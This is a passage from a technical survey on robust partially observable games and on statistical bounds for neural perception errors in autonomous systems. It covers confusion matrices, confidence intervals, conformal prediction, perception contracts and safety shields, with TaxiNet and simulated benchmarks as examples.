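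If the player sees the true state, it often makes no difference whether nature's choice is fixed or can change. Bovy and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Garud Iyengar for rectangular sets, in which nature's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for another. The player then needs no memory, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice, and the value is the same either way. With partial observation, the player does need memory, and nature can exploit what the player has observed so far. Bovy and colleagues prove that the values can then differ, even for rectangular sets. In their example, the optimal value is 66⅔ if nature's choice is fixed and 65½ if it can change.

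The value when nature can change its choice is never higher than the value when its choice is fixed, because nature can still make the same choice every time. A designer who does not know which assumption holds can therefore solve the changing version and get a guarantee that is valid in both cases.

The order of play can matter much more. In another example, the value is 150 if nature chooses first and 30 if it chooses after seeing the player's action. A simple bet gives the same values. Action a pays 300 with probability p, action b pays 300 with probability 1 − p, and nature picks p between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action first, it sets the chance of winning to 0.1, so the player expects 30. If nature has to pick p first, the player can choose between a and b with equal probability and expect 150. The version in which nature moves first fits percept errors that do not react to the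 player's current action, such as those from a scratched lens, while the version in which it moves second fits an adversary who can dazzle a camera after seeing which way it turns.

Bovy and colleagues then translate each robust process into a zero-sum partially observable stochastic game in which the player and nature take turns. The game's state includes the choices that have become permanent. Every pair of strategies earns the same payoff in the game as in the original process. They prove that when the number of steps is fixed, an optimal strategy always exists and the order of sup and inf in the formula makes no difference, even though nature has infinitely many assignments to choose from. They leave open whether this also holds for discounted payoffs without a final step.

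Earlier methods often left their assumptions implicit. Of the six that Bovy and colleagues classify, four solve the version where nature can change its choice and sees the action, and two solve the version where nature chooses first and its choice stays fixed. One of the four, by Soroush Saghafian, starts from a problem with one fixed but unknown model, yet its algorithm solves the version where the choice can change.

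### Goals without a time limit

Designers often state safety requirements as goals with no final step, such as never entering a bad state. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, study a broad class of such goals. Their uncertainty sets are rectangular and have finitely many corners, as intervals do. Nature chooses anew at each step, after seeing the action. They prove that a robust POMDP can be converted into a partially observable stochastic game, and vice versa, in polynomial time.

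A robust process can be turned into a game by letting the opponent pick a corner of the uncertainty set at each step. The opponent can reach every point between the corners by choosing among them at random. Turning a game into a robust process is harder, and this conversion shows that robust processes are in general no easier to solve than games against a real opponent with hidden information.

Because of the conversions, known results about games also apply to robust processes. The table lists these results for the case where nature sees the true state and the player does not. "Exponential" means that an algorithm exists, but its worst-case running time must grow exponentially with the size of the model. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every model.

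| Goal | In every possible run | With probability 1 | With probability as close to 1 as desired | With at least a given probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter a bad state | exponential | exponential | exponential | undecidable |
| Reach a target | exponential | exponential | undecidable | undecidable |
| Visit a target infinitely often | exponential | exponential | undecidable | undecidable |
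| Enter a bad state only finitely often | exponential | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

If the player sees the state too, the questions in the first three columns can be answered in linear or quadratic time. Hidden information therefore causes most of the difficulty. Even when the probabilities are known exactly and there is no nature, it is undecidable whether a player with partial observation can reach a target with at least a given probability.

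For a vehicle, the question in the last column might be whether some strategy keeps the probability of ever crashing below 1%. A designer can avoid the undecidable version by fixing the number of steps. Whether a strategy avoids a crash in every possible run is decidable, but the answer doesn't depend on how often the network errs, so a percept that occurs once in a million cases counts as much as one that occurs half the time.

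### Combining nature with an opponent

In a zero-sum game that already has an opponent, the opponent can also make nature's choices. At each step, the opponent picks both a move and a corner of the set of percept rates. In the guard game, this means picking a door and a rate of 60% or 90% for the right-hand signal. If there are finitely many states and actions and the opponent sees everything, the result is an ordinary one-sided game, which the finite version of heuristic search value iteration can solve. The solution is a strategy that depends only on percepts.

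If the perception model is fixed during play and there are finitely many candidates, the opponent picks one before play starts, and that choice becomes a hidden part of the state that never changes. If the candidates form an interval, checking only the endpoints can miss the worst case. For example, suppose a strategy fails whenever two successive percepts disagree, and each percept is independently "left" with the same probability p, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The probability of failure is 2p(1 − p), which is zero at both endpoints and highest when p is ½. If the model could change between percepts, the strategy could fail every time, because the first percept could always be "left" and the second always "right".

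The same idea suggests a remedy for the brittle beliefs in neuro-symbolic games. For example, the model could let the opponent choose which of two labels the network outputs within 10 cm of the border between them. Player 1 would then consider both labels possible there, so receiving the wrong one would no longer rule out the true state. However, Player 1 would no longer have a single correct belief, because its belief would depend on the choices it attributes to the opponent. Some safety shields track bounds on each state's probability for this reason. The published neuro-symbolic games do not include such moves.

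### Adversaries that choose what each player sees

With several players, each may have its own faulty perception. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, define a state-adversarial Markov game, in which every player has its own adversary. The adversary sees the true state and chooses which state to show the player, from a permitted set that always includes the true one. Showing a false state affects the player's action but does not change the true state. All players receive the same reward, and each acts only on the state it is currently shown.

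The main example has two players, two actions and two states. In state 1, the players earn 1 and move to state 2 if they choose the same action; otherwise they earn nothing and stay. In state 2, they earn 1 and stay if they choose different actions; otherwise they earn nothing and return to state 1. The adversaries can show either state at any time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total payoffs are as follows:

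| Players' strategy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act correctly for the state shown, no adversaries | 100 | 100 |
| Act correctly for the state shown, worst adversaries | 0 | 0 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 |
| Always choose different actions | 0 | 100 |
| Always choose the same action | 50.25 | 49.75 |

The adversaries cannot affect the last three strategies, because those strategies ignore the percept. No strategy is best from both starting points. To earn 100 from state 2, the players must choose different actions whatever they see, because the adversaries could show them state 1. But players who always do this never leave state 1 if they start there.

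Han and colleagues ask whether such games have a robust equilibrium, in which no player and no adversary can gain by deviating, whatever the current state. They prove that each state, taken separately, has a stage-wise equilibrium. The proof treats the state as a one-move game in which a player's move is a complete plan, with an action for each percept the adversary might choose. Plans for different states can conflict. If states 1 and 2 can both produce the percept "state 1", their equilibria may require different responses to it, but the player has to respond the same way in both states. They show that some games therefore have no equilibrium that holds in all states.

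They propose a less demanding goal, called a robust agent policy, which maximises the worst-case payoff averaged over the probabilities of the starting states. They prove that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. If the example always starts in state 2, the players should always choose different actions. If both starts are equally likely, each of the last three strategies in the table averages 50.

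To find such policies in larger games, Han and colleagues train neural networks for the players and the adversaries against each other. In a simulated task where three agents must spread out to cover landmarks, their method scored −401 against the trained adversaries, while three standard methods scored between −516 and −572 (higher is better). Without perturbation, the standard methods scored between −382 and −391. These scores are not a guarantee, because an adversary stronger than the trained ones may exist.

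He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, reach a more positive conclusion in a very similar model. They prove that a robust equilibrium exists if states and actions are finite, rewards are bounded and shared, the rules do not change over time, and the adversaries' perturbations are one-to-one. The last condition explains the difference from Han and colleagues. He and colleagues take it to mean that an adversary who does not randomise permutes the states, so no two true states look the same. A fixed permutation only renames the states, and Han and colleagues prove that it turns the problem into an ordinary Markov game. In Han and colleagues' own model, an adversary can make several true states look alike. Real perception errors often do the same, as when a network that misses a pedestrian gives the same output as for an empty road.

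However, the condition that He and colleagues give is weaker than a permutation. It requires only that, within each true state, different choices by the adversary produce different percepts. In their two-state example, an adversary can alter the percept in one state and leave it unchanged in the other, so that both states look the same. It is therefore safest to rely on the theorem only where the adversary's relabeling of the states is a permutation.

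Both results assume that the players share one reward. He and colleagues need this assumption to turn the problem into a zero-sum game between the team of players and the team of adversaries, so their existence theorem does not cover a vehicle and a pedestrian whose goals only partly coincide. The negative result still applies to any broader class of games that includes team games, because that class also includes the team games without a robust equilibrium.

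Even where a robust equilibrium exists, it can be worth less than an ordinary one. In the example of He and colleagues, a close variant of the two-state game, the ordinary equilibrium without adversaries is worth 100, while the robust equilibrium is to choose at random and is worth 50. Their learning algorithm came within 0.01 of this value. In one ordinary equilibrium, the first player relies on its percept and the second ignores its own. If an adversary falsifies the first player's percept with probability q at each step, this pair earns 100(1 − q), so random play is better only when q is above ½. He and colleagues report tests against adversaries that falsify percepts more often than not, which is the range where the robust strategy does better.

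### Robust Markov games

Most research on robust games with several players concerns parts of the model other than perception. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues) considers players who are unsure of, for example, each other's rewards. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) gives each player its own set of possible transition probabilities, all those within a chosen total variation distance of a reference model. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a contamination model, in which, with some fixed probability, an arbitrary distribution replaces the reference distribution. In all this work the players see the true state.

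Shi and colleagues use an example about a fisherman and the authorities to show how sensitive an ordinary equilibrium can be. The fisherman loses the licence after 100 punishments. The computed equilibrium leads to no punishments when one parameter of the environment is 0.051, but to the loss of the licence when it is 0.049. The robust solution is nearly the same for both values.

They also calculate how many samples a learner needs if it can draw from the reference model for any state and combination of actions. The number their algorithm needs grows with the product of the players' action counts, while their lower bound for any algorithm grows only with the largest count. With three players who have ten actions each, these factors are 1,000 and 10, so it remains unclear how many of the algorithm's samples are necessary.

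The term "robust equilibrium" has two meanings in this literature. For Shi and colleagues, each player maximises its own worst-case payoff, given the other players' strategies. He and Parker set a much stronger condition, requiring the same strategies to be an equilibrium under every model in the set. Suppose a player has two actions. The first gives a payoff of 1 under model A and 0 under model B, and the second does the reverse. Choosing between them with equal probability secures an expected payoff of ½ under either model. But whatever the player does, switching would gain at least ½ under one of the models, so no strategy is optimal, or even nearly optimal, under both.

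He and Parker's learning method for two players allows for this possibility. It returns either an approximate equilibrium of the true game or a certificate that the true game has no exact equilibrium in which each player's choice depends only on the current state. The certificate is correct with high probability, but the method may also return an approximate equilibrium when no exact one exists. During learning, a central program controls both players, and the designer must know in advance which transitions are possible. For perception, the designer would similarly need a complete list of the percepts that each state can produce, which is hard to obtain for a neural network that receives camera images.

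*Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL Using Curriculum Learning* (Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues, 2023) defines a single game with separate uncertainty sets for percepts, actions, rewards and transitions, but does not prove that the game has an equilibrium. The definition distinguishes uncertain transitions, which change where the system goes, from uncertain percepts, which change only what a player knows about the system. A robot that slips on a wet floor can correct its course if it sees where it has ended up, but a robot with a faulty camera may not know that anything is wrong.

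A solver for uncertain transitions can be far off when the real uncertainty is in the percepts. In the guard game, it would assume that the guard sees the attacker's door directly, so it would compute a guarantee of 100%. The guard actually sees only the signal, whose rate at the right door may be as low as 60%, and can secure at most 69.2%.

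## Measuring perception error from labelled data

The bounds on loss need a value for the mismatch ε, and the robust strategies need a set of possible perception models. Designers can get both from labelled data, meaning sensor readings paired with the true state.

### Confusion matrices

A confusion matrix counts how often a network outputs each label in each true state. Dividing each count by the total for its true state estimates the probability that the network outputs that label in that state.

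Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built a perception model in this way for TaxiNet, the network in the earlier taxiing example. It belongs to an experimental Boeing system and estimates both the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to the line. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted the distances into five classes and the headings into three, and compared the outputs with the true positions for 11,108 images. The counts for the heading were as follows:

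| True heading | Output "straight" | Output "left" | Output "right" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67.5% |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

These rates replaced the camera and the network in a simple model of the aircraft and its controller, with no opponent. Standard software then computed the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The size of the table depends on the number of labels, not the size of the network, so the method works for networks far too large for the polyhedra calculation in neuro-symbolic games.

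To keep the model simple, Păsăreanu and colleagues treated errors in distance and heading as independent. This makes the joint percept rates wrong if both errors have a common cause, such as glare. They point out that a single table for pairs of distance and heading would avoid this.

The table also contains a zero because none of the 2,101 images of left-pointing aircraft produced the output "right". The true error rate could still be as high as 0.14% (at 95% confidence), and treating it as exactly zero would make a player's beliefs as brittle as they are in the neuro-symbolic games.

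Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a filter that discards an image if the network's internal activity matches patterns linked to large errors. Heading accuracy was 76% on the 9,125 images that passed, compared with 70% on the full set. The filter also changes the percept rates, so a strategy computed without it would be based on the wrong rates once the filter is on. The team therefore made a new confusion matrix from the images that passed.

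### Confidence intervals for every entry

A Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of rates compatible with a count. If a percept occurs k times in n independent images of the same state, the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer occurrences would have probability α/2, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. The interval contains the true rate with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the sample size. Scarbro and Mangal chose it over a common approximate interval, which can miss the true rate too often when samples are small or the rate is close to 0 or 1.

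A perception model has many entries, and each entry's confidence interval has its own chance of missing the true rate. With separate 95% intervals for 16 states, the chance that at least one misses is 56% if the misses are independent. This is a serious problem in a game because an opponent may find the state where the interval is wrong. By the union bound, the probability that any interval misses is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so a designer who wants 95% confidence overall divides the permitted 5% among all entries. All intervals then hold at once with probability at least 95%, whichever state the opponent picks.

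The heading table has nine entries, so for 95% confidence overall, each interval can have a 0.56% chance of missing the real rate. For an aircraft pointing right, the rates of the three outputs are uncertain by about ±3.1, ±3.0 and ±1.9 percentage points. Since the rates must add up to 100%, the total variation distance between the estimated and real rates is at most about 0.03. The limits for the other two headings are smaller because their estimates are more precise. So ε is at most about 0.03 with 95% confidence.

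In a one-move game, this mismatch lowers the guarantee by at most 3% of the payoff range. Over 20 percepts, the coupling bound allows the modelled and real play-outs to differ almost half the time. A designer can also give the intervals to a robust solver, whose guarantee holds with 95% confidence against every opponent, provided the percept rates do not change.

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure, which are harder to compute. Their software could not analyse more than four steps within two hours, whereas the calculation without intervals took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. They also left out transitions that never occurred in the data, so the intervals don't account for errors that were absent from the sample.

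### How many images it takes

The simplest case is a network that makes no mistakes on the test images. If its true error rate in some state is p, it classifies n independent images of that state correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To establish an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the designer needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires at least 299 images. To cover 16 states at once with the same overall confidence, the designer uses the union bound and replaces 0.05 with 0.05/16, which requires 574 images per state, or 9,184 in total.

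These figures use only an upper limit and count all wrong labels as one kind of error. Scarbro and Mangal compute a two-sided interval for every pair of state and percept. Their TaxiNet model has 256 pairs (16 states times 16 percepts), so they need more images to show that a percept absent from the data is uncommon.

| What the data should establish with 95% confidence | Images per state |
|---|---|
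| Error rate of at most 1% in one state, no errors observed | 299 |
| The same, one error observed | 473 |
| Error rate of at most 1% in each of 16 states, no errors observed | 574 |
| Rate of at most 1% for each unobserved percept, with two-sided intervals for 256 pairs | 919 |
| Error rate of at most 0.05% in each of 16 states, no errors observed | about 11,500 |
| Error rate of at most one in a million in one state, no errors observed | about 3 million |

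At a mismatch rate of 0.05%, the coupling bound adds at most one percentage point to the crash probability over 20 steps. Reaching this rate for all 16 states takes about 185,000 images.

A network that is often wrong needs more data for the same ε, because error rates near 50% are the hardest to estimate. To reduce ε from 0.03 to 0.01 in the heading example, the designer would need about 19,000 images of aircraft pointing right instead of 1,972.

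The images also have to cover every state. Boeing's 11,108 images average almost 700 for each of the 16 states, but only 398 show an aircraft at the far left of the taxiway, counting all three headings. The network put 101 of these in the correct distance class. Ordinary taxiing produces few such images, which gives an opponent a reason to push the aircraft there.

All these numbers are calculated as if the images were independent. Successive frames of a video look alike, so 299 frames from ten seconds of taxiing may contain little more information than a single frame.

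### Variation within a cell

Percept rates can also vary within a state that covers a cell of positions. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that allows for this. Its example is a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle but brakes only while its network detects the obstacle. One experiment simulates a detector that detects the obstacle 62% of the time at 30 metres, 50% at 35 and 38% at 40. If one cell covers 30 to 40 metres, its average rate is about 50%. More data would narrow the interval around 50% until it excluded the true rates at both ends of the cell.

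The method has three steps:

1. Divide the possible distances into cells.
2. Calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each cell, using the union bound over the cells.
3. Fit a smooth S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to all the data. Widen each interval at both ends by the amount that the curve rises or falls across the cell.

For the cell from 30 to 40 metres, the third step widens the interval by about 24 percentage points at each end, so it runs from roughly 26% to 74%. Smaller cells need less widening, but each contains fewer images, so the second step gives a wider interval.

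The intervals turn the system into an interval Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states in which each transition probability may lie anywhere in a given range. The model also leaves open which cell comes next, because the current cell doesn't determine the car's exact position. Software computes the lowest and highest probability of avoiding a collision over all these possibilities. The lowest corresponds to nature's worst choice in a robust game.

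Cleaveland and colleagues proved that the true probability of avoiding a collision lies between these two numbers, with at least the chosen confidence. The proof assumes that the widening in the third step is at least as large as the real variation within each cell, which the data cannot guarantee. A logistic curve in one variable can only rise or only fall, so it will barely change if a reflection blinds the detector in a 20 cm strip in the middle of a 10-metre cell. But the detector will always fail against an opponent who can stop the car in that strip.

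In the test with the simulated detector, the car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The computed range contained the observed probability of avoiding a collision for every cell width. Without the widening, it did only for very small cells. Cleaveland and colleagues also tried 70% of the widening, and that was still enough in this example.

They then used YOLO11, an off-the-shelf object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA. They collected 181,000 labelled frames from 500 runs at a constant 6 m/s, and tested the predictions in another 500 runs, in which the car started at 20 m/s with the braking controller active. The car crashed in 330 of these test runs (66%, with a 95% interval from 62% to 70%). The method's range contained this whole interval for every cell width. An earlier method, which used the estimated rates without confidence intervals, never produced a range that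 contained it.

This experiment includes control-based shift, because the car's speed and the time it spent at each distance differed between the data and the test. It doesn't include deployment shift, because the simulator and detector were the same throughout.

The method also treats errors in successive frames as independent, given the distance. A real detector that misses a car in one frame will probably miss it in the next. At a detection rate of 50%, the chance of ten misses in a row is about 0.1% if the errors are independent, but 50% if the detector repeats its first result every time. The percept rates are the same in both cases, so a confusion matrix cannot distinguish them.

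### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds the size of an error without estimating any rates. Suppose a designer measures the error of a network's position estimate on 99 images and sorts the errors by size. If these images and a new one are exchangeable, meaning every order of the 100 images is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. So with probability at least 95%, the new error is no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 known errors.

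With N known errors and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the kth smallest error, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If k is greater than N, there are too few data for any bound, so a 95% bound needs at least 19 errors. The method requires only that the errors be exchangeable, as independent samples from one distribution always are, so it works for any network and any error distribution.

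Frames within a run are not exchangeable, because each depends on those before it. A designer can avoid this by treating each run as a single sample and recording its largest error. The bound then holds with probability 1 − α for all steps of a new run at once, even if errors persist from frame to frame.

A single error bound for the whole run has to be large enough for the states where perception is worst. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, therefore divide the states into regions and calculate a bound for each region from the largest error there in each run. They split a 5% failure probability among the regions so that, by the union bound, all the bounds hold together with probability 95%. They choose the regions by solving an optimisation problem on separate runs, so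 that the choice doesn't bias the bounds.

Reachability analysis then computes the set of states the system could reach at each step if all errors stayed within their bounds. A real run stays inside these sets with probability at least 95%, so if none of them contains an unsafe state, the run is safe with at least that probability.

Geng and colleagues applied this to two simulated systems. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car with a weak engine must swing back and forth to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from images. In the other, a one-tenth-scale racing car takes a corner, and a network processes its laser scans. For each system they recorded 4,000 runs and kept half for testing. They compared their bounds with those from an earlier method, which depend on the time step instead of the region. The table lists the version of each method that gave the smallest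 sets.

| System and type of bound | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the error bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, seven regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car, time steps | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, nine regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, time steps | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, using seven regions made the sets 21% smaller than with the earlier method, but they took five times as long to compute. With only two regions, the sets were much larger than with the earlier method. For the racing car, the two methods gave sets of almost the same size, but the regional bounds proved that the car stays at least 21 cm from the walls, compared with just under 20 cm for the earlier method.

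Geng and colleagues say the Mountain Car test involves distribution shift, because they trained the network on sharp images and tested it on blurred ones. However, they also used blurred images in the runs from which they calculated the bounds. The result shows that the method can account for a known loss of image quality, but they didn't test it on a loss that begins after the error is measured.

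### Perception contracts

A perception contract assigns to each true state a set of permitted outputs, without any probabilities. For a taxiing aircraft, it might permit position errors of up to 1 metre near the centre line but only 30 cm near the edge. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require a contract to have two properties:

- Conformance: in every state and environment under consideration, the network's output is in the permitted set.
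- Correctness: the system meets its safety requirement whichever permitted outputs it receives.

If both hold, and the states considered include every state the system can reach, the real system is safe. This guarantee suits games well because it doesn't depend on how often each state occurs or on whether errors are independent, and it would hold even if the opponent could choose the errors. But a contract must permit even an output that occurs once in a million images, and there may then be no controller that is safe against every permitted output.

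For a network that processes camera images, nobody can check every possible image, so designers estimate conformance from samples. Li and colleagues fit the permitted sets so that a chosen fraction of sampled outputs falls inside them. They then use Hoeffding's inequality, which states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

true fraction ≥ observed fraction − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Bounding the difference to at most one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 samples. That is far more than 299 because the inequality requires the same number of samples however low the error rate is. The inequality also applies only to a contract that was complete before sampling began. Li and colleagues fit the contract to the same samples, so a strict guarantee would need new ones.

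An estimated contract loses much of its advantage over statistical bounds, because the true fraction of conforming outputs is an average over the mix of states and environments the tester samples from. If 99% of outputs conform, the other 1% may all come from one state.

Li and colleagues use contracts mainly to find out where a system can operate safely. Their algorithm fits a contract for a range of lighting conditions and checks whether it is correct. If the check fails, the algorithm narrows the range and repeats until it proves the requirement or finds a counterexample. They applied it to an aircraft that starts its landing approach 2,300 metres out and to a drone that flies through gates. The algorithm identified a low sun as one of the possibly unsafe conditions.

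*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses contracts during operation, when the true state is unknown. It therefore reverses the contract to compute the set of states that could have produced the current output. This set resembles a belief without probabilities. If some of its states are dangerous, the controller acts as if the most dangerous one were true.

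Miao and colleagues tested the method on simulated cars with cruise control in various kinds of weather. Perception errors had led to a safety violation in 45 scenarios. With the correction, 33 of these (73%) ended safely, and the cars took 2.8% longer on average to complete the corrected scenarios. They attribute the remaining 12 failures to reversed contracts that did not fully conform, so the computed set could leave out the true state. They had learned these sets from data and could check them only on samples.

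### Changes in the visited states

Relying on an overall error rate is unsafe in a game because the opponent influences which states occur, and collecting more data does not solve this problem. TaxiNet's overall error rate for heading is 30%, and 11,108 images are enough to place it between 29% and 31% with 95% confidence. But if an opponent or a steady crosswind keeps the aircraft pointing right, the error rate rises to 48%.

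A conformal bound calculated from whole runs can fail in the same way. Suppose the position error reaches 2 metres in the 3% of measured runs that pass close to the edge of the taxiway, and never exceeds 30 cm in the others. The 95% bound is then at most 30 cm. If an opponent forces every run to the edge, the error exceeds the bound every time. The new runs come from a different distribution, so they are not exchangeable with the measured ones.

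Regional bounds reduce this problem but do not remove it. In Geng and colleagues' guarantee for a region, a run that never enters the region counts as a success. If only 0.5% of runs enter a region whose permitted failure probability is 0.7%, the guarantee holds however large the errors there are. Geng and colleagues calculate each bound from the runs that do enter, which gives more protection. But an opponent can still make a large error more likely by keeping the system in the region for longer, or steer it to the worst part of the region.

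The table shows which bounds remain valid when conditions change. The last column covers a change in the percept rates that the designer has not measured.

| Bound | Different states visited | Percept rates changed |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals for each state | valid if the rates are constant within each cell | not valid |
| Intervals widened for variation within cells | valid if the widening is large enough | not valid |
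| Overall error rate | not valid | not valid |
| Conformal bound for whole runs | not valid in general | not valid |
| Conformal bounds for regions | not valid in general, but less sensitive | not valid |
| Contract that holds for most samples | not valid in general | not valid |
| Contract that holds for every image | valid | valid only in the environments it covers |

A robust strategy keeps its guarantee if the new rates happen to lie within the old intervals, but the data provide no evidence that they will.

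### Changes in the light

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measured how much lighting changes TaxiNet's percept rates. They split the images into bright and dark groups and made a confusion matrix for each. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones.

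Some of these errors matter more than others. For an aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the network gave the correct label for 964 bright images and the wrong label "on the line, heading left" for 44. For dark images, it gave the correct label for 499 and the same wrong label for 621. The controller published by Păsăreanu and colleagues turns right when it receives this wrong label, so in the dark the aircraft would often turn away from a line it was already following. For an aircraft slightly left of the line and pointing straight ahead, the network gave the same wrong label for 39 bright images and 765 dark ones. That error does no harm with this controller, because it also turns right for the correct label.

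Watson and colleagues then computed the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line within 40 steps, given at least a 90% probability that it starts on the line and pointing straight ahead.

| Confusion matrix used | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright images | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
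| Dark images | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

A designer with only bright images would compute a failure probability of 3%, but the real probability in the dark would be about 18 times as high. Pooling all the images gives an estimate that is wrong for both conditions.

With a separate matrix for each condition, a designer can also allow for conditions that change in an unknown order. Watson and colleagues divide the time into blocks, each with one kind of lighting. Suppose that, from any starting distribution in some class, the aircraft fails during a block with probability at most q in every measured condition, and that if it doesn't fail, its distribution at the end of the block is in the same class. Then the probability of failure over k blocks is at most 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, whatever the order of conditions. With q = 1% and ten blocks, this is 9.6%. The bound would hold even if an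 opponent chose before play when the lighting changes. It covers only conditions with labelled data, so it doesn't cover a wet taxiway at night unless someone has collected labelled images of one.

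## Simulation trials of safety shields under wrong perception

While a system is running, a shield can also use confidence intervals for percept rates to decide which of a controller's actions to block. The shield doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it could guard a strategy computed for a game. Researchers have tested several such shields in simulation, where they know the true state and can set the percept rates themselves.

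### The interval shield

Scarbro and Mangal begin with a shield for a system with perfect perception. For each true state, the shield lists the actions that keep the system inside a chosen safe set with probability at least γ. They assume the transition probabilities are known exactly, so the percept rates are the only uncertain part of the model.

When perception is imperfect, the shield has to use beliefs about the true state. Different percept rates within the intervals lead to different beliefs after the same history, and the interval shield keeps a set that contains all of them. When the controller proposes an action, the shield computes the probability that the list permits that action in the true state. It allows the action only if this probability is at least a threshold β under every belief in the set.

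The exact set is too complicated to track, because the number of its corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The interval shield therefore stores only the lowest and highest probability of each state. After each action and percept, it updates these limits with linear programs that

- move the beliefs forward with the transition probabilities;
- multiply the probability of each state by the rate of the received percept there, which may lie anywhere in its interval;
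- rescale the results so that they sum to one; and
- find the lowest and highest probability that each state can now have.

The multiplication and the rescaling are not linear. A change of variables handles the rescaling exactly, but Scarbro and Mangal replace the products with linear inequalities that every possible product satisfies. The resulting set contains every possible belief but may also contain impossible ones, so the shield sometimes blocks an action that is safe enough. The calculation also lets the percept rates change at every step, as in a robust game where nature can change its choice.

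In their worked example, the state is 1 or 2 and never changes. The probability of state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then outputs a percept whose rate is between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The new probability of state 1 is lowest if it started at 0.4 and the percept is as rare as possible in state 1 and as common as possible in state 2:

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538.

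The opposite choices give the highest probability:

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.871.

Suppose an action is safe only in state 1 and β is 0.6. The interval shield blocks the action, because the probability of state 1 could be as low as 0.538. A shield that used the midpoint of each range would compute 0.727 and allow it.

The guarantee follows from the two thresholds. Suppose the system starts in the safe set and the real percept rates lie within the intervals. At each step, the perfect-perception list permits the chosen action with probability at least β, and a permitted action keeps the system in the safe set with probability at least γ. The probability of staying safe for H steps is therefore at least (βγ)ᴴ. Because the intervals come from data, the bound holds only with the confidence level the designer chose for them. It also assumes that the shield always leaves at least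 one action available.

With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, the guarantee is about 36%. To guarantee 95%, β would have to be at least 0.9974. Control-based shift does not affect the guarantee, but deployment shift can. If the real rates are within a total variation distance of 0.01 of some rates inside the intervals, the coupling argument from the section on long games shows that the guarantee drops by at most 18 percentage points, leaving at least about 18%.

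### Four benchmarks and two kinds of percept rates

Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on four simulated systems.

| Benchmark | Task | States | Percepts | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | keep an aircraft near the centre line | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Obstacle | move through a grid without hitting obstacles | 50 | 3 | 25 |
| CartPole | balance a pole on a moving cart | 82 | 82 | 15 |
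| Refuel | move through a grid without crashing or running out of fuel | 344 | 29 | 30 |

TaxiNet's percept rates come from real taxiing images, and CartPole's come from a network the two researchers trained. They made up the rates for Obstacle and Refuel. They also removed the percepts in Refuel that directly showed a crash or an empty tank, because a trained controller could otherwise solve the task almost perfectly without a shield.

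In every benchmark, the controller is a neural network that chooses an action from the last ten percepts and actions. It learned by trial and error without a shield, with a penalty for failing. If the shield blocks its choice, a random allowed action replaces it. If the shield blocks every action, the run ends and counts as stuck. A run is safe if it reaches the last step without failing or getting stuck.

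None of the benchmarks has an opponent who moves. Scarbro and Mangal set the percept rates in two ways. With random rates, each run drew its own rates from the intervals. With adversarial rates, a search program looked for the rates in the intervals that caused the most failures, and every run used the rates it found. The program searched against the interval shield where that shield was fast enough, and Scarbro and Mangal tested the other shields with the same rates.

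The search for adversarial rates was fairly weak because it tested each candidate set on only five runs, so worse rates may exist. With β at 0.95, the interval shield on TaxiNet failed more often with random rates (34%) than with adversarial ones (27%). That difference could be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that the search had found especially harmful rates.

### Failing and getting stuck

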